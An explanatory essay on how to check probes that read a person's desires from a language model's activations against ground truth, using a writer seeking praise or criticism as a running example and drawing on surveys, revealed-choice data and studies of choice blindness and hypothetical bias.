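# Validating Probes of a Real Person's Desires Against Ground Truth

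## What a desire probe reads and what it would mean for it to be right

A desire probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that estimates what a person wants from the internal state of a language model while the model processes that person's message. Its output is called the *decoded desire*. Validating the probe means comparing that output with *ground truth*, an independent record of what the person wants, such as their answer in a survey or an option they picked. Researchers often make an easier comparison, either with a label that came with the message or with the language model's own estimate of what the person wants. A probe can match either of these and still be wrong about the person.

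The running example is a person who has finished her first short story and pastes it into a chat with an assistant. She wants either praise or criticism, and her message may state which, hint at it, or give no sign.

### Activations, probes and held-out accuracy

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a long series of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The vectors at each stage are called *activations*, and in real models each has thousands of entries. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position, so any information in the message that affects the start of the reply must have reached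 that position by then. That makes the last position before the reply a natural place to put a probe, and Kwon (2026) put one there in *They Infer What You Meant*.

To train a probe, a researcher collects messages with labels, say $z = 1$ for senders who want praise and $z = 0$ for senders who want criticism. The researcher runs each message through the model, leaves the model's own parameters alone, and saves the activation $h$ from one chosen layer and position. A logistic probe computes

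$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that the sender wants praise. If $w \cdot h + b$ comes to 0, the estimate is 0.5; if it comes to 2, the estimate is about 0.88. Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that make the following sum small, usually with a penalty on large weights:

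$$-\sum_i \left[ z_i \log \hat{p}_i + (1 - z_i) \log (1 - \hat{p}_i) \right]$$

Confident mistakes add the most to the training loss. The researcher then tests the probe on labelled messages that were not used in training. The held-out accuracy is the share of these messages for which $\hat{p}$ falls on the correct side of 0.5.

Kwon's version used 120 messages about 60 things a sender had made, such as a birdhouse. Each thing appeared in two messages with identical closing words (a *matched pair*), once after a clause implying that the sender wanted recognition and once after a clause asking for blunt evaluation. On Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe's accuracy on phrasings absent from its training was 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24. A classifier based only on which words occurred scored 0.48, about chance.

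A score of 1.00 shows only that the label can be predicted from the activations for messages built like these. The probe may not work on other messages, a problem that has already appeared with a different kind of probe. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones, with high accuracy on their own data. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained no negated statements. When they added some ("Paris is not the capital of France"), accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The original held-out statements also lacked negations, so testing on them could not expose the problem. Similarly, in the short story example, if everyone in the dataset who wants criticism also mentions a deadline, the probe could learn to detect deadlines and still pass its test.

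A model may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, points out that this question stays open because researchers train the probe separately from the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, accordingly accepts probes as evidence that information is present, but not that the model relies on it. It also warns against inferring from low accuracy that the information is absent, since the probe may just have been too simple.

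Belinkov also points out that a probe can only test for a property someone has already defined. This limitation is mild for grammar, since linguists have workable definitions of nouns and verbs, but serious for desires, because defining them is a large part of the work.

### Which desire

Philosophers disagree about what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Other theories define desire by the pleasure a person would take in the outcome, or by the outcome seeming good to her. The choice of theory can change how a person's desire is labeled. Suppose the writer would open a page of criticism before a page of compliments, and would be miserable while reading it. She wanted the criticism according to the action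 theory, but that is much less clear on the pleasure theory.

Checking a probe requires a working definition of desire, even if this question stays unsettled. Here a desire is a person's preference for one outcome over stated alternatives, at a stated time or over a stated period. The definition includes time because it is part of what the person wants. In the encyclopedia's example, Nora desires tea, and there is a fact about whether she would be satisfied by drinking a cup soon, drinking one someday, or just having a cup that she never drinks. The definition includes alternatives because a preference is always for one thing over another. Decision theorists go further and use a large enough set of pairwise preferences to derive how strongly a minimally rational person wants each thing.

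One message can involve several desires. The *literal request* is what the sender asks for, taken literally. The *purpose* is what the sender hopes to get by sending the message. A *standing preference* is one that the person holds across many occasions, even when nothing brings it to mind. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, makes a somewhat similar distinction between a user's immediate desires, the final goals behind them, and background standards that the user might never think to mention. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words. Someone who asks for a bug fix probably wants the whole program to work and to stay in the same programming language.

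Suppose the writer shares her story and asks, "What do you think?" Her literal request is for an opinion. Her purpose tonight is to have someone notice that she finished. Her standing preference, which she has held for a year and will still hold on Monday, is for strict criticism of everything she writes. All three can be true at once. A probe that outputs "criticism" is right about her standing preference and wrong about her purpose, and her literal request doesn't settle whether the probe is right.

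So a study has to specify in advance which of these it claims to read. A usable claim might be that, on the evening she sends this message, the writer prefers a reply that offers acknowledgement without critique to one that lists weaknesses. A claim about what she prefers over a whole year would be different, and one evening's message would be weak evidence for it. According to the encyclopedia, a person's readiness to act on a desire can vary with mood or tiredness while the desire itself seems to stay the same. Adding alternatives also changes the claim. A probe trained only on the original two labels would have to give one of them even if she might most like help finding a magazine, or praise first and criticism next week.

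### From the person to the probe

Between the writer's desire and the probe's output there are two intermediate steps:

$$D \rightarrow T \rightarrow H \rightarrow \hat{D}$$

She wants something ($D$) and writes a text ($T$). The model computes activations from the text ($H$), and the probe computes the decoded desire from the activations ($\hat{D}$). $T$ has to include everything the model receives, such as earlier messages or stored notes about her. For a fixed model, the activations then depend on her desire only through the text. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, applies to chains of this kind:

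$$I(D; \hat{D}) \leq I(D; H) \leq I(D; T)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. No step can put back what an earlier step left out.

Suppose a hundred people send the same sentence, "Here is my first short story", with the same story attached. Seventy hope for praise and thirty for criticism. The model computes the same activations for everyone, so the probe gives the same output for everyone. The best possible probe therefore outputs "praise" and is wrong about thirty people. A larger model would not correct these errors, though more text from each person might.

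*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Tiago Pimentel and colleagues, uses this inequality to argue that, under a very mild assumption, a model's activations contain as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. If that carries over to desires, then whenever the text reveals what the writer wants, the activations do too, whether or not the model has drawn any conclusion about her. A powerful enough probe could work out her desire on its own from what amounts to a copy of the text. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, which can compute little on their own. Even a linear probe's success shows that the information is easy to extract, and calling that information the model's belief requires a further argument.

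Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for counting a representation as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. What researchers decode should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherent when someone rephrases the same content, and uniform across topics, and the model should use the representation in producing its output. They had in mind a model's beliefs about whether sentences are true, so applying the conditions to beliefs about a user is an extension, though it seems a natural one. They also discuss the philosopher Harding's requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent. This matters here because, if the model has a belief about what the writer wants, that belief can be false, and a probe that reads it correctly will then be wrong about her.

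### Three claims that a good score might support

The chain offers three things to compare the probe's output with, and each comparison supports its own claim:

- *The label is decodable.* On held-out messages, the output agrees with the label in the dataset.
- *The probe matches the model's belief.* The output agrees with what the model takes the sender to want, whether or not the model is right.
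- *The probe matches the person.* The output agrees with ground truth about the sender.

A label can be decodable from the model's activations even when the probe misses the model's belief about what the user wants. Suppose every training message states the wish outright, with "just celebrate this with me" labeled as appreciation and "tear it apart" as criticism. The probe learns to detect these statements well. Then the writer sends her story and mentions only that it is a birthday present for her mother. The model may well infer that she wants appreciation, but the probe may output "criticism" because her message contains no such statement.

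Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, measured this kind of failure in probes for attributes such as gender, income and benign or adversarial intent. They trained the probes on messages that began with an explicit cue about the user. On further messages of that kind, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 on macro-F1, which weights every class equally. On natural conversations, the same probes scored 0.43 against the model's *revealed belief*, which the researchers inferred from its answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. Scores for two other models fell from 0.98 to about 0.40. None of the attributes was a wish for praise or criticism, so the size of the drop may not carry over to desires.

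Kwon's result is more encouraging. A probe trained on stated wishes correctly classified all 23 messages in a later test, including ones that named no wish. But Kwon wrote and labeled those messages, so the test measures whether the probe can decode the labels from new wording. It doesn't separately measure what the model believed.

A probe can also match the model's belief and be wrong about the person. Suppose the writer hopes to hear that the story is wonderful, but types "be as blunt as you like" because she thinks that is how serious writers talk. If the model infers that she wants criticism, a probe that outputs "criticism" reads the model's belief correctly, but that belief is mistaken. Such mistakes may be common or systematic. When Holmov and colleagues decoded the average of each model's user representations, they found the same default user in all three models: male, European,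 middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. A probe that accurately reported this default for a woman in Lagos would match the model but misdescribe her. The researchers warn that such beliefs may be inaccurate or stereotyped, but they did not set out to compare them with who the users were.

Finally, the probe can correctly identify what a person wants while the assistant still gives her the wrong reply. In Kwon's experiment, the probe could perfectly decode the intent of senders who wanted recognition, but Qwen2.5-3B withheld unsolicited feedback from them in only 65% of cases. Kwon fixed the intents by construction and used no real senders, so the experiment doesn't test whether the probe agrees with actual people.

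A probe reading that matches the person's desire doesn't guarantee a match with the model's belief either. The writer's three exclamation marks might affect the activations in a way that the probe detects but the model doesn't use. The probe would then be right about her while the model was wrong. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about both the model and the writer therefore has to compare the probe's reading with both the model's belief and the writer's actual desire.

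Validating a desire probe starts with ground truth, because without it nobody can test whether the probe's readings match the person's desires. Ground truth can come from what people report about themselves or from what they choose, and studies sometimes use synthetic personas (invented users with assigned wants) instead. A study then has to rule out that the probe is detecting the wording of the message or scoring well because of a flaw in the test. After that, it can separate the probe's errors from the model's and measure agreement with a particular person. The same checks can then be applied, in the same order, to the published studies.

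## Asking people what they want: surveys and self-reports

The most direct way to get ground truth is to ask the person what she wants. Her answer, called a *self-report*, can be used to score a probe only if it is independent of the information the probe had access to. So the language model must never receive the answer, and the person must give it before she sees what the model or the probe inferred about her. Researchers can easily break either condition without noticing.

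### Collecting the answers

Timing matters because people's goals change while they chat. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) traced who introduced each requirement in 638 logged chats between people and commercial assistants. The models did only 11–26% of the goal-shaping, but as the chats went on, users added more and more requirements prompted by the assistant's replies. In a small hand-sorted sample, about 60% of these requirements followed a draft or other material from the assistant, which gave the user something to react to.

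Suppose the writer wants acknowledgement when she sends her story. The assistant remarks that the ending is abrupt, and ten minutes later she most wants a better ending. If a researcher asks her what she wanted only after the conversation, she may well mention the story's ending. That would be a fair answer about the conversation, but if it were used to label her first message, a probe's correct reading of that message would be scored as an error.

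Asking her before she writes can change the message. If the question mentions praise and criticism, she may repeat one of those words, making her desire easier for the probe to detect than it would otherwise have been. For a claim about a single message, the best time to ask is probably just after she sends it and before she sees the reply, which the interface can hold back until she answers. In a long conversation, the researcher can ask once, after a randomly chosen message, because asking after every message would start to influence the next one. It is better to ask about a standing preference, such as her year-long taste for strict criticism, on another day.

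An open question ("What were you hoping to get back?") lets her name a want that the researcher never thought of, but someone then has to sort the answers into categories. Whoever does the sorting should see the answers without the messages, or the wording of the messages will creep into the labels. Fixed options are easier to score and can match the probe's labels exactly. It makes sense to ask the open question first, because the fixed options would supply her with vocabulary. A fixed version might be:

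> Which reply would you rather get to the message you just sent?
>
> - One about what works in the story, with no list of weaknesses
> - One that lists the weaknesses
> - I have no preference
> - Something else (please describe)

This wording describes two replies. Asking "Do you want honest feedback?" would be worse, because few people would answer no. The researcher should randomize the order of the first two options for each person. Without the third option, someone who hasn't thought about the matter would have to invent a preference on the spot, and the dataset would record it as a desire.

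To keep the answer out of the model's input, the researcher collects it in a separate form, links it to the chat only by a participant number, and saves everything the model received, including hidden instructions and stored notes. Memory features are a likely source of leaks. If the writer takes the survey inside her usual assistant account, the assistant may store a note that she likes blunt feedback and add it to later chats, where the probe would simply be picking up her survey answer.

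### What PRISM recorded

Few researchers have run a survey like this, but a large public dataset links people's survey answers to their own chats. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Participants filled in a survey and were then asked to have six live conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The top-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two replies per turn for the participant to score. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

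Two features of the procedure are worth copying. The sliders recorded a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, because a visible number can pull later scores towards it (anchoring). Kirk and colleagues also did not personalise the models, so the survey answers were not part of the models' input. A researcher who reuses the data would lose this separation by pasting a participant's survey answers into the model's instructions.

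PRISM's fields differ a lot in how much they reveal about wants:

| Field | When participants gave it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for how an AI model should behave, in the participant's own words | Before the chats | A standing preference about replies |
| Sliders for the importance of traits such as factuality or creativity | Before the chats | A standing preference about replies |
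| Short description of their values | Before the chats | Values, with no particular reply in view |
| Age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion, country | Before the chats | Demographics only |
| Scores for each reply | During the chats | A preference among the replies on offer |
| Ratings of why they chose the top model | After each chat | Stated reasons for a preference |
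| Written feedback, including what an ideal interaction would look like | After each chat | Something close to a purpose, in hindsight |

When a probe decodes a demographic fact about a participant, such as her age or religion, we can infer her desires from that fact only by assuming that she wants what other people in her group want.

None of these fields records what a participant wanted from a message when they sent it. The written feedback comes closest, but participants wrote it after seeing the replies. The researchers also partly set the purposes of the conversations, since they paid people to chat and steered four of the six topics. So PRISM can support claims about how someone wants assistants to behave in general, but it is poorly suited to a claim like "this evening she wants acknowledgement".

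Even for standing preferences, some survey fields make poor tests because nearly everyone agrees. Average importance ratings for factuality, fluency and helpfulness fell between 86 and 89 out of 100, so a probe that output "wants factual replies" for every participant would look accurate. Ratings varied much more on whether a model should reflect the participant's own values (mean 54, standard deviation 26), so a probe that predicted those answers would be detecting differences between people. Kirk and colleagues also found that the survey ratings correlated only weakly with participants' ratings of the same traits after real conversations, which makes a general preference from the survey an unreliable label for what someone wants in a particular message. They suggest that the topics, the models or the task design may explain the weak correlation.

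### Precision and recall against a survey

People usually want more than one thing, so a single right-or-wrong score may not be enough. If $P$ is the set of wants that a system predicts for someone and $S$ is the set that she states, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap S|}{|P|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Precision falls when the probe predicts wants the writer doesn't have, and recall falls when it misses wants she does have. Suppose she reports wanting acknowledgement, help with commas, and the name of a magazine, and the probe predicts that she wants acknowledgement and criticism. Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1/3. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.4.

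In *GISTBench*, Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of scoring to the interests of people who watch short videos. They gave language models a user's viewing history, asked for a list of the user's interests, and compared the lists with what 593 users had reported in a survey inside the product. DeepSeek-R1 had the best precision, 62.3%, with recall of 60.0%. The study scored written predictions and used no probes or activations, but the same scoring would work for decoded desires.

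The researchers also scored the same models without the survey. A predicted interest counted as verified if the model cited enough supporting behaviour for it, for example two deliberate actions (such as a save or a share) or three videos watched at length, without too many skips. Precision was roughly the share of predicted interest categories that were verified. Recall was measured against the categories that at least one of the tested models had verified for that user. A separate specificity score measured whether another model, given only the name of the interest, could pick out the cited videos from a pool of 50.

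Across eight language models, the survey-based and behaviour-based scores had a rank correlation of 0.67. Models with better survey scores tended to have better behaviour scores, but this doesn't show whether what users report about themselves fits what they watch. With only eight data points, the correlation also falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Most of the agreement comes from the two smallest models, which are at the bottom of both rankings. Among the other six, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.2.

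The survey and the behavioural test sometimes disagree widely. Qwen3-VL-235B found more of the users' stated interests than any other model (66.1% recall), but its behaviour-based precision was only 25.0%. Qwen2.5-72B ranked sixth of eight against the survey and second on behaviour. Fostiropoulos and colleagues think the survey measures the identity that users state, while the behavioural test measures the interests that their behaviour supports. They may be right, but poor citation could also explain the low precision. An interest failed the behavioural test whenever the model cited too little evidence for it, even if the user had watched fifty such videos, so Qwen3-VL-235B may have identified the users' interests correctly without citing enough evidence.

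A desire probe has to be tested across people, because a researcher needs to know whether its outputs differ between the writer and someone who wants something else. A correlation between the average scores of eight systems can't show that.

### Why outside annotators are a weaker source

Surveys are slow and expensive, so researchers often pay people to read messages and label what the senders want. But these annotators see only the text, so their labels, like the probe's output, are limited to what can be inferred from it.

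Of the hundred people who send the same sentence, seventy hope for praise. Sensible annotators who know that most senders want praise will label every message "praise", just as the best probe does. The probe's labels then match the annotators' labels 100% of the time, but match what the senders wanted only 70% of the time. Hiring more annotators removes careless mistakes, but the thirty errors remain because every annotator reads the same sentence.

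Something similar happens with real messages. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found groups of participants who opened with essentially the same question. One group, which asked whether God exists, contained seven religious and seven irreligious people. Even when the dialogue was the same, people in such groups differed in which replies they preferred. An annotator who saw only the question could not tell them apart.

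High agreement with experts can therefore be misleading. In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that simulates users, which required labelling the intent of each user turn. Three experts labelled 1,315 real turns using six intents, such as starting a new task, amending the current one or correcting the assistant. The researchers then compared the experts' labels with those of a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 when the model saw the turn, but 0.60 when the model had to predict the next intent from only the earlier conversation and a short user profile.

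Both figures measure agreement between a model and experts. Neither measures how well the experts agreed with each other, and nobody asked the users. The intents also describe moves in a conversation rather than desires. "Amend" means that the user changed the task, whatever she hoped to gain by it. The text provides nearly all the evidence needed for labels like this, and the fall from 0.82 to 0.60 gives some idea of how much the turn's own words contribute. If researchers labeled hidden wants the same way, the model and the experts could reach an equally high kappa by drawing the same wrong conclusion from the same words.

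Annotators are still useful for estimating how much of the answer a careful reader could get from the text at all.

### Showing people the inference

An easier kind of self-report is to show someone what an AI inferred about her and ask whether it is right. Several recent studies have done this, and some included goals. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses a person's exported ChatGPT history to make inferences in six categories, including goals. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves and gave 77.2% of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' study, ten people reviewed a system's analysis of their own chats, including the goals it had extracted, and rated its match with their own view above 4 out of 5 on average.

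These numbers are encouraging, but they don't measure how often such systems are right about what people want. The 77.2% covers all six categories, so the figure for goals alone could be higher or lower. The rated inferences also weren't a random sample, because participants picked half of them for standing out and the tool picked the rest for being sensitive. Ratings of displayed inferences can only measure precision, so they wouldn't show whether the tool had missed what a participant wanted most.

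The participants' complaints may be more useful than the average. One objected that the tool had turned a single request into an ongoing pattern, mistaking a purpose for a standing preference. Another had pasted in a job description, and the tool had treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant. Ratings can also reflect how comfortable people are with a statement as well as how accurate it is. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025), people who labelled inferences from their own computer use were conflicted about statements that seemed to judge them, such as a statement that one participant was unhappy with their job.

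A more basic problem is that showing people an analysis can change their answers. After seeing the analysis of their chats, participants in Kim and colleagues' study changed their estimates of who had contributed what by nearly two points on a five-point scale. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) describes something similar when people rated their own personality traits and then compared their ratings with an AI's. In 99 of 411 evaluations, they looked for a middle ground between the two. One person had rated themselves 1 out of 5 for ingratiation, which they took to mean sycophancy, while the AI had given them a 4. After seeing examples of their own routine compliments, they settled on 2 to 3.

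Such revisions may well be improvements. Kim and colleagues think their participants had misjudged their own contributions, and the person with the compliments had misunderstood the question. But once someone has adjusted her answer towards the AI's, it is no longer an independent check on the AI. A researcher should collect the blind answer first, score the probe against it, and treat any later revision as separate data. It would also help to show participants some inferences that the system made about other people. If they accept 60% of those, a 77% acceptance rate for their own is much weaker evidence of accuracy.

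### Do people know what they want?

Psychologists have argued for two decades about how readily people accept a wrong answer as their own. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected at the time on only 13% of these trials. Many who didn't object explained a choice they had never made. The researchers named this *choice blindness*. A 2006 dissertation titled *Choice Blindness* describes later experiments on the taste and smell of two consumer goods, in which people noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

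Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the experiment on a task closer to this one. Fifty people chose the better of two AI replies and then justified their choice. On four trials per person, the screen showed the reply they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen when they were asked to justify it. They detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people detected none.

Nisbett and Wilson had already argued in 1977 that people can't observe how they make their choices. In one study they described, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) present choice blindness as a way to resume that work, because no experimental programme had continued it.

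Critics reply that many of the participants did notice. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, point out that these experiments count a swap as undetected if the participant says nothing, although nobody has told participants to speak up. Their study measured pupil size, which increases with surprise, while people chose between pictures. Across two experiments with 64 people, pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported anything, and participants often admitted afterwards that they had noticed and kept quiet. There is less evidence about swaps that people never reported, even later. In the first experiment, only 11 people had any such trials with usable data.

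Detection rates also depend heavily on how researchers count and what they change. In a Singaporean replication, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants reported 16.9% of 160 swaps immediately, but 75% of the 32 participants had reported at least one by the end. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, where the researchers altered people's ratings, participants caught 40.5% of 264 changes. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews with the original participants had ruled out a fear of speaking up. Wu argues that the dispute hardly matters for collecting labels, since someone who notices an error and says nothing produces the same bad label as someone who misses it.

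That seems right about labels that people give by approving what is on the screen, but it is much less damaging to a blind self-report. In all the swap experiments, the participant chooses first and the researcher tampers with the choice afterwards, so the results give little reason to doubt the original choice. Choice blindness is a reason to doubt the writer if she reads on a screen that she wanted criticism and agrees, but not if she picks "one that lists the weaknesses" before anyone has shown her anything. Because people are bad at explaining their choices, a survey should ask her which reply she would rather have, and researchers should give little weight to her explanation.

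The harder objection is that people may have no desire to report until someone asks. On this view, they form a preference while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. The stockings fit this view well, since the pairs were identical and the preference came from their position. The after-effects of choice blindness that Wu reviews also fit. People who were given a face they hadn't chosen tended to choose it later, and people whose political answers had been secretly reversed shifted their voting intentions.

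How much of this applies to the writer depends on how much she cares. Preferences about stockings and strangers' faces are low-stakes. People noticed more of the swaps when these concerned their moral attitudes, but still only 33% to 50% of them. Someone who has just finished her first story probably has a fairly definite hope about the reply, while someone asking for a packing list may have no view about its tone until a researcher asks about it. A researcher can find out which case applies by giving two fair wordings of the question to random halves of the sample, and by asking some people twice. If the answers shift with the wording, the survey provides no stable desire for the probe to match, and a low score is weak evidence against the probe.

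People can give a stable answer because it sounds good, even if it isn't true. A participant in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* explained a self-rating by saying it was "about how I want to be presented", and another preferred to seem less sentimental and worried at work than their messages suggested. A writer who thinks serious authors ask for blunt criticism will ask for it in her message, and she may well give the same answer in the survey. The probe, the message and the self-report would then agree and all be wrong. An anonymous form helps a little, as does an introduction explaining that many people want only encouragement. But if she is also deceiving herself, better survey design won't reveal it, and the researcher would have to offer her both kinds of reply and see which one she opens.

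## Observing what people choose

The writer may say she wants criticism and still open the reply that is full of praise. A *revealed choice* is an option a person picks, treated as evidence of what she wants. Researchers like revealed choices because they don't require introspection and leave less room for answers that merely sound good. But people also choose things they don't want, or choose from a set that leaves out what they want most. Researchers therefore need to check a choice as carefully as a self-report before using it as ground truth.

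### Turning choices into labels

The label for a choice depends on both the option a person took and the alternatives. In a pairwise pick, both options are on record. A buyer weighs a product against its price and other uses for the money. Someone who clicks a link chooses it over everything else on the screen, which the researcher may not have saved. With a completed task, the researcher has to infer the goal. For example, if the writer asks for a list of magazines and then formats a cover letter, she probably wants to submit her story.

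People pick inconsistently, and nobody offers them every possible pair, so researchers often fit a model that puts all the options on one scale. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each option $i$ a score $s_i$ and sets the probability that a person picks $i$ over $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}} = \sigma(s_i - s_j)$$

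where $\sigma$ is the same function that a logistic probe uses. Suppose that over several months an assistant keeps offering the writer two kinds of reply. She picks acknowledgement over a list of weaknesses 15 times out of 20, and the list over a full rewrite 12 times out of 20. The gaps between the scores are $\ln(15/5) \approx 1.10$ and $\ln(12/8) \approx 0.41$. If the rewrite gets a score of 0, the list gets 0.41 and acknowledgement gets 1.50. The model then predicts that she would pick acknowledgement over a rewrite with probability $\sigma(1.50) \approx 0.82$, although she has never faced that pair. If she later faces it and picks the rewrite half the time, a single scale doesn't describe her well, perhaps because she wanted different things on different evenings.

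The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the scores can't show whether she wanted any of these replies.

Pooling picks from many people causes a more serious problem for probes. Suppose the hundred people who sent the same sentence each pick the reply they were hoping for. Seventy pick praise and 30 pick criticism, a gap of 0.85. One person who picked praise on 70% of occasions would produce the same gap. AI developers often fit the model to pooled picks, which is reasonable if they want to know what most people like. But pooled scores give everyone the same label, so a researcher has to keep each person's picks separate to test whether a probe distinguishes people who want praise from people who want criticism.

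### When a choice reveals a desire

A choice is good evidence of a desire if the person knew the options, the choice had consequences for her, and habit or impulse didn't drive it. Choices in chat data may not meet any of these conditions.

In an ordinary chat the assistant writes only one reply. If the writer reads some praise, says thanks and leaves, she hasn't turned down criticism, because the assistant didn't offer any. Showing her two complete replies gives her a choice, but she may read only the opening lines. The replies will also differ in length and quality, so she might pick the critical one because it is better written. Having her choose between short descriptions of the replies reduces these problems.

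Often, the choice also has no consequences for the person making it. HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic released to help train helpful and harmless assistants, consists of pairs of replies with one marked as better. Paid crowdworkers held the conversations and compared the replies. A worker who asked for a cover letter may not have been applying for a job, and nothing in her life depended on which letter she preferred. She was judging quality under Anthropic's instructions. For the harmlessness part, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, so their messages are an even poorer guide to what they wanted for themselves. A probe that predicted these labels perfectly would agree with the raters but might not agree with users. Participants in PRISM had slightly more at stake, because the conversation continued with the model they scored highest, but they were also taking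 part for pay.

Habit is the easiest of the three to detect. Some people always tap the reply on the left, or give every answer a thumbs-up out of politeness. If the interface randomizes the positions and the writer still picks the left-hand reply 18 times out of 20, her picks are weak evidence of whether she prefers praise or criticism. Impulse is harder to spot, because an impulsive choice depends on the content of the replies.

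### Answers that cost nothing

Economists have measured how much consequences matter by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the sale is real. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 such studies. Hypothetical amounts were on average 21% higher than real ones, and this difference, known as *hypothetical bias*, was larger for more valuable products. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons from 50 papers, found that hypothetical amounts averaged 3.2 times the real ones. The size of the bias evidently depends a lot on what researchers ask about and how they ask.

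Warning people about hypothetical bias doesn't reliably remove it. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) examined twelve articles that tested such warnings. Three found that the warning worked, and four reported mixed results.

A bias that raised everyone's answer by the same proportion would have little effect on a probe's labels, because people would stay in the same order. A bias that favours one option affects them more. A writer who asks for criticism in a survey doesn't have to read any, but in a real chat she does. Hypothetical questions may therefore exaggerate how many people want criticism, although none of these studies tested that.

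Researchers can make a participant's answer binding instead of hypothetical. In one method that Schmidt and Bijmolt describe, a participant states the most she would pay for a product, and the researcher draws a price at random. If her stated amount is at least as high as the drawn price, she must buy the product at the drawn price. Her answer determines whether she buys but not what she pays, so she has no reason to misstate her maximum. Overstating it can force her to buy at a price she finds too high, and understating it can prevent her from buying at a price she would accept.

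A related method would suit chat better. A participant makes several picks, and the researcher then makes one of them binding at random. The writer could see five pairs of reply descriptions and pick one from each, knowing that she will receive one of the five replies she picks. Companies often can't run real-payment studies because the product doesn't exist yet, but an assistant can write the chosen reply in seconds.

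### Intending and doing

Reports and actions also diverge when people are asked about something they can actually do. Psychologists have, for example, asked people whether they intend to exercise or eat healthily, and checked later whether they did. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and later behaviour across 465 studies. Squaring that correlation shows that intentions accounted for about 18% of the variation in what people did.

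A correlation doesn't show that intentions cause behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pools 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments shifted intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. Some of that behaviour change probably didn't come from the intentions, because Conner and Norman note that behaviour still shifted by 0.20 in 15 further experiments where intentions barely moved.

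People can mean what they say and still not do it, because their intentions may change before the time comes to act. In one study in Conner and Norman's review, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people with relatively stable intentions and at 0.27 among those with less stable intentions. The link between intentions and behaviour is also weaker among people in deprived circumstances, possibly because the same goal requires more money, time or effort than they can spare.

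The person must have been able to act on her options, as well as know about them. If the writer never submits her story, a researcher may label her "doesn't want to be published" when she just doesn't have time because she works two jobs. Choosing between two replies on a screen takes almost no effort, so the intention-behaviour gap is probably a smaller problem for short chats than for the long projects they are meant to support.

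### Engagement and impulse

Online platforms mostly learn what people want from *engagement*, meaning clicks, replies and time spent. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared engagement with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants went through the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see others like it.

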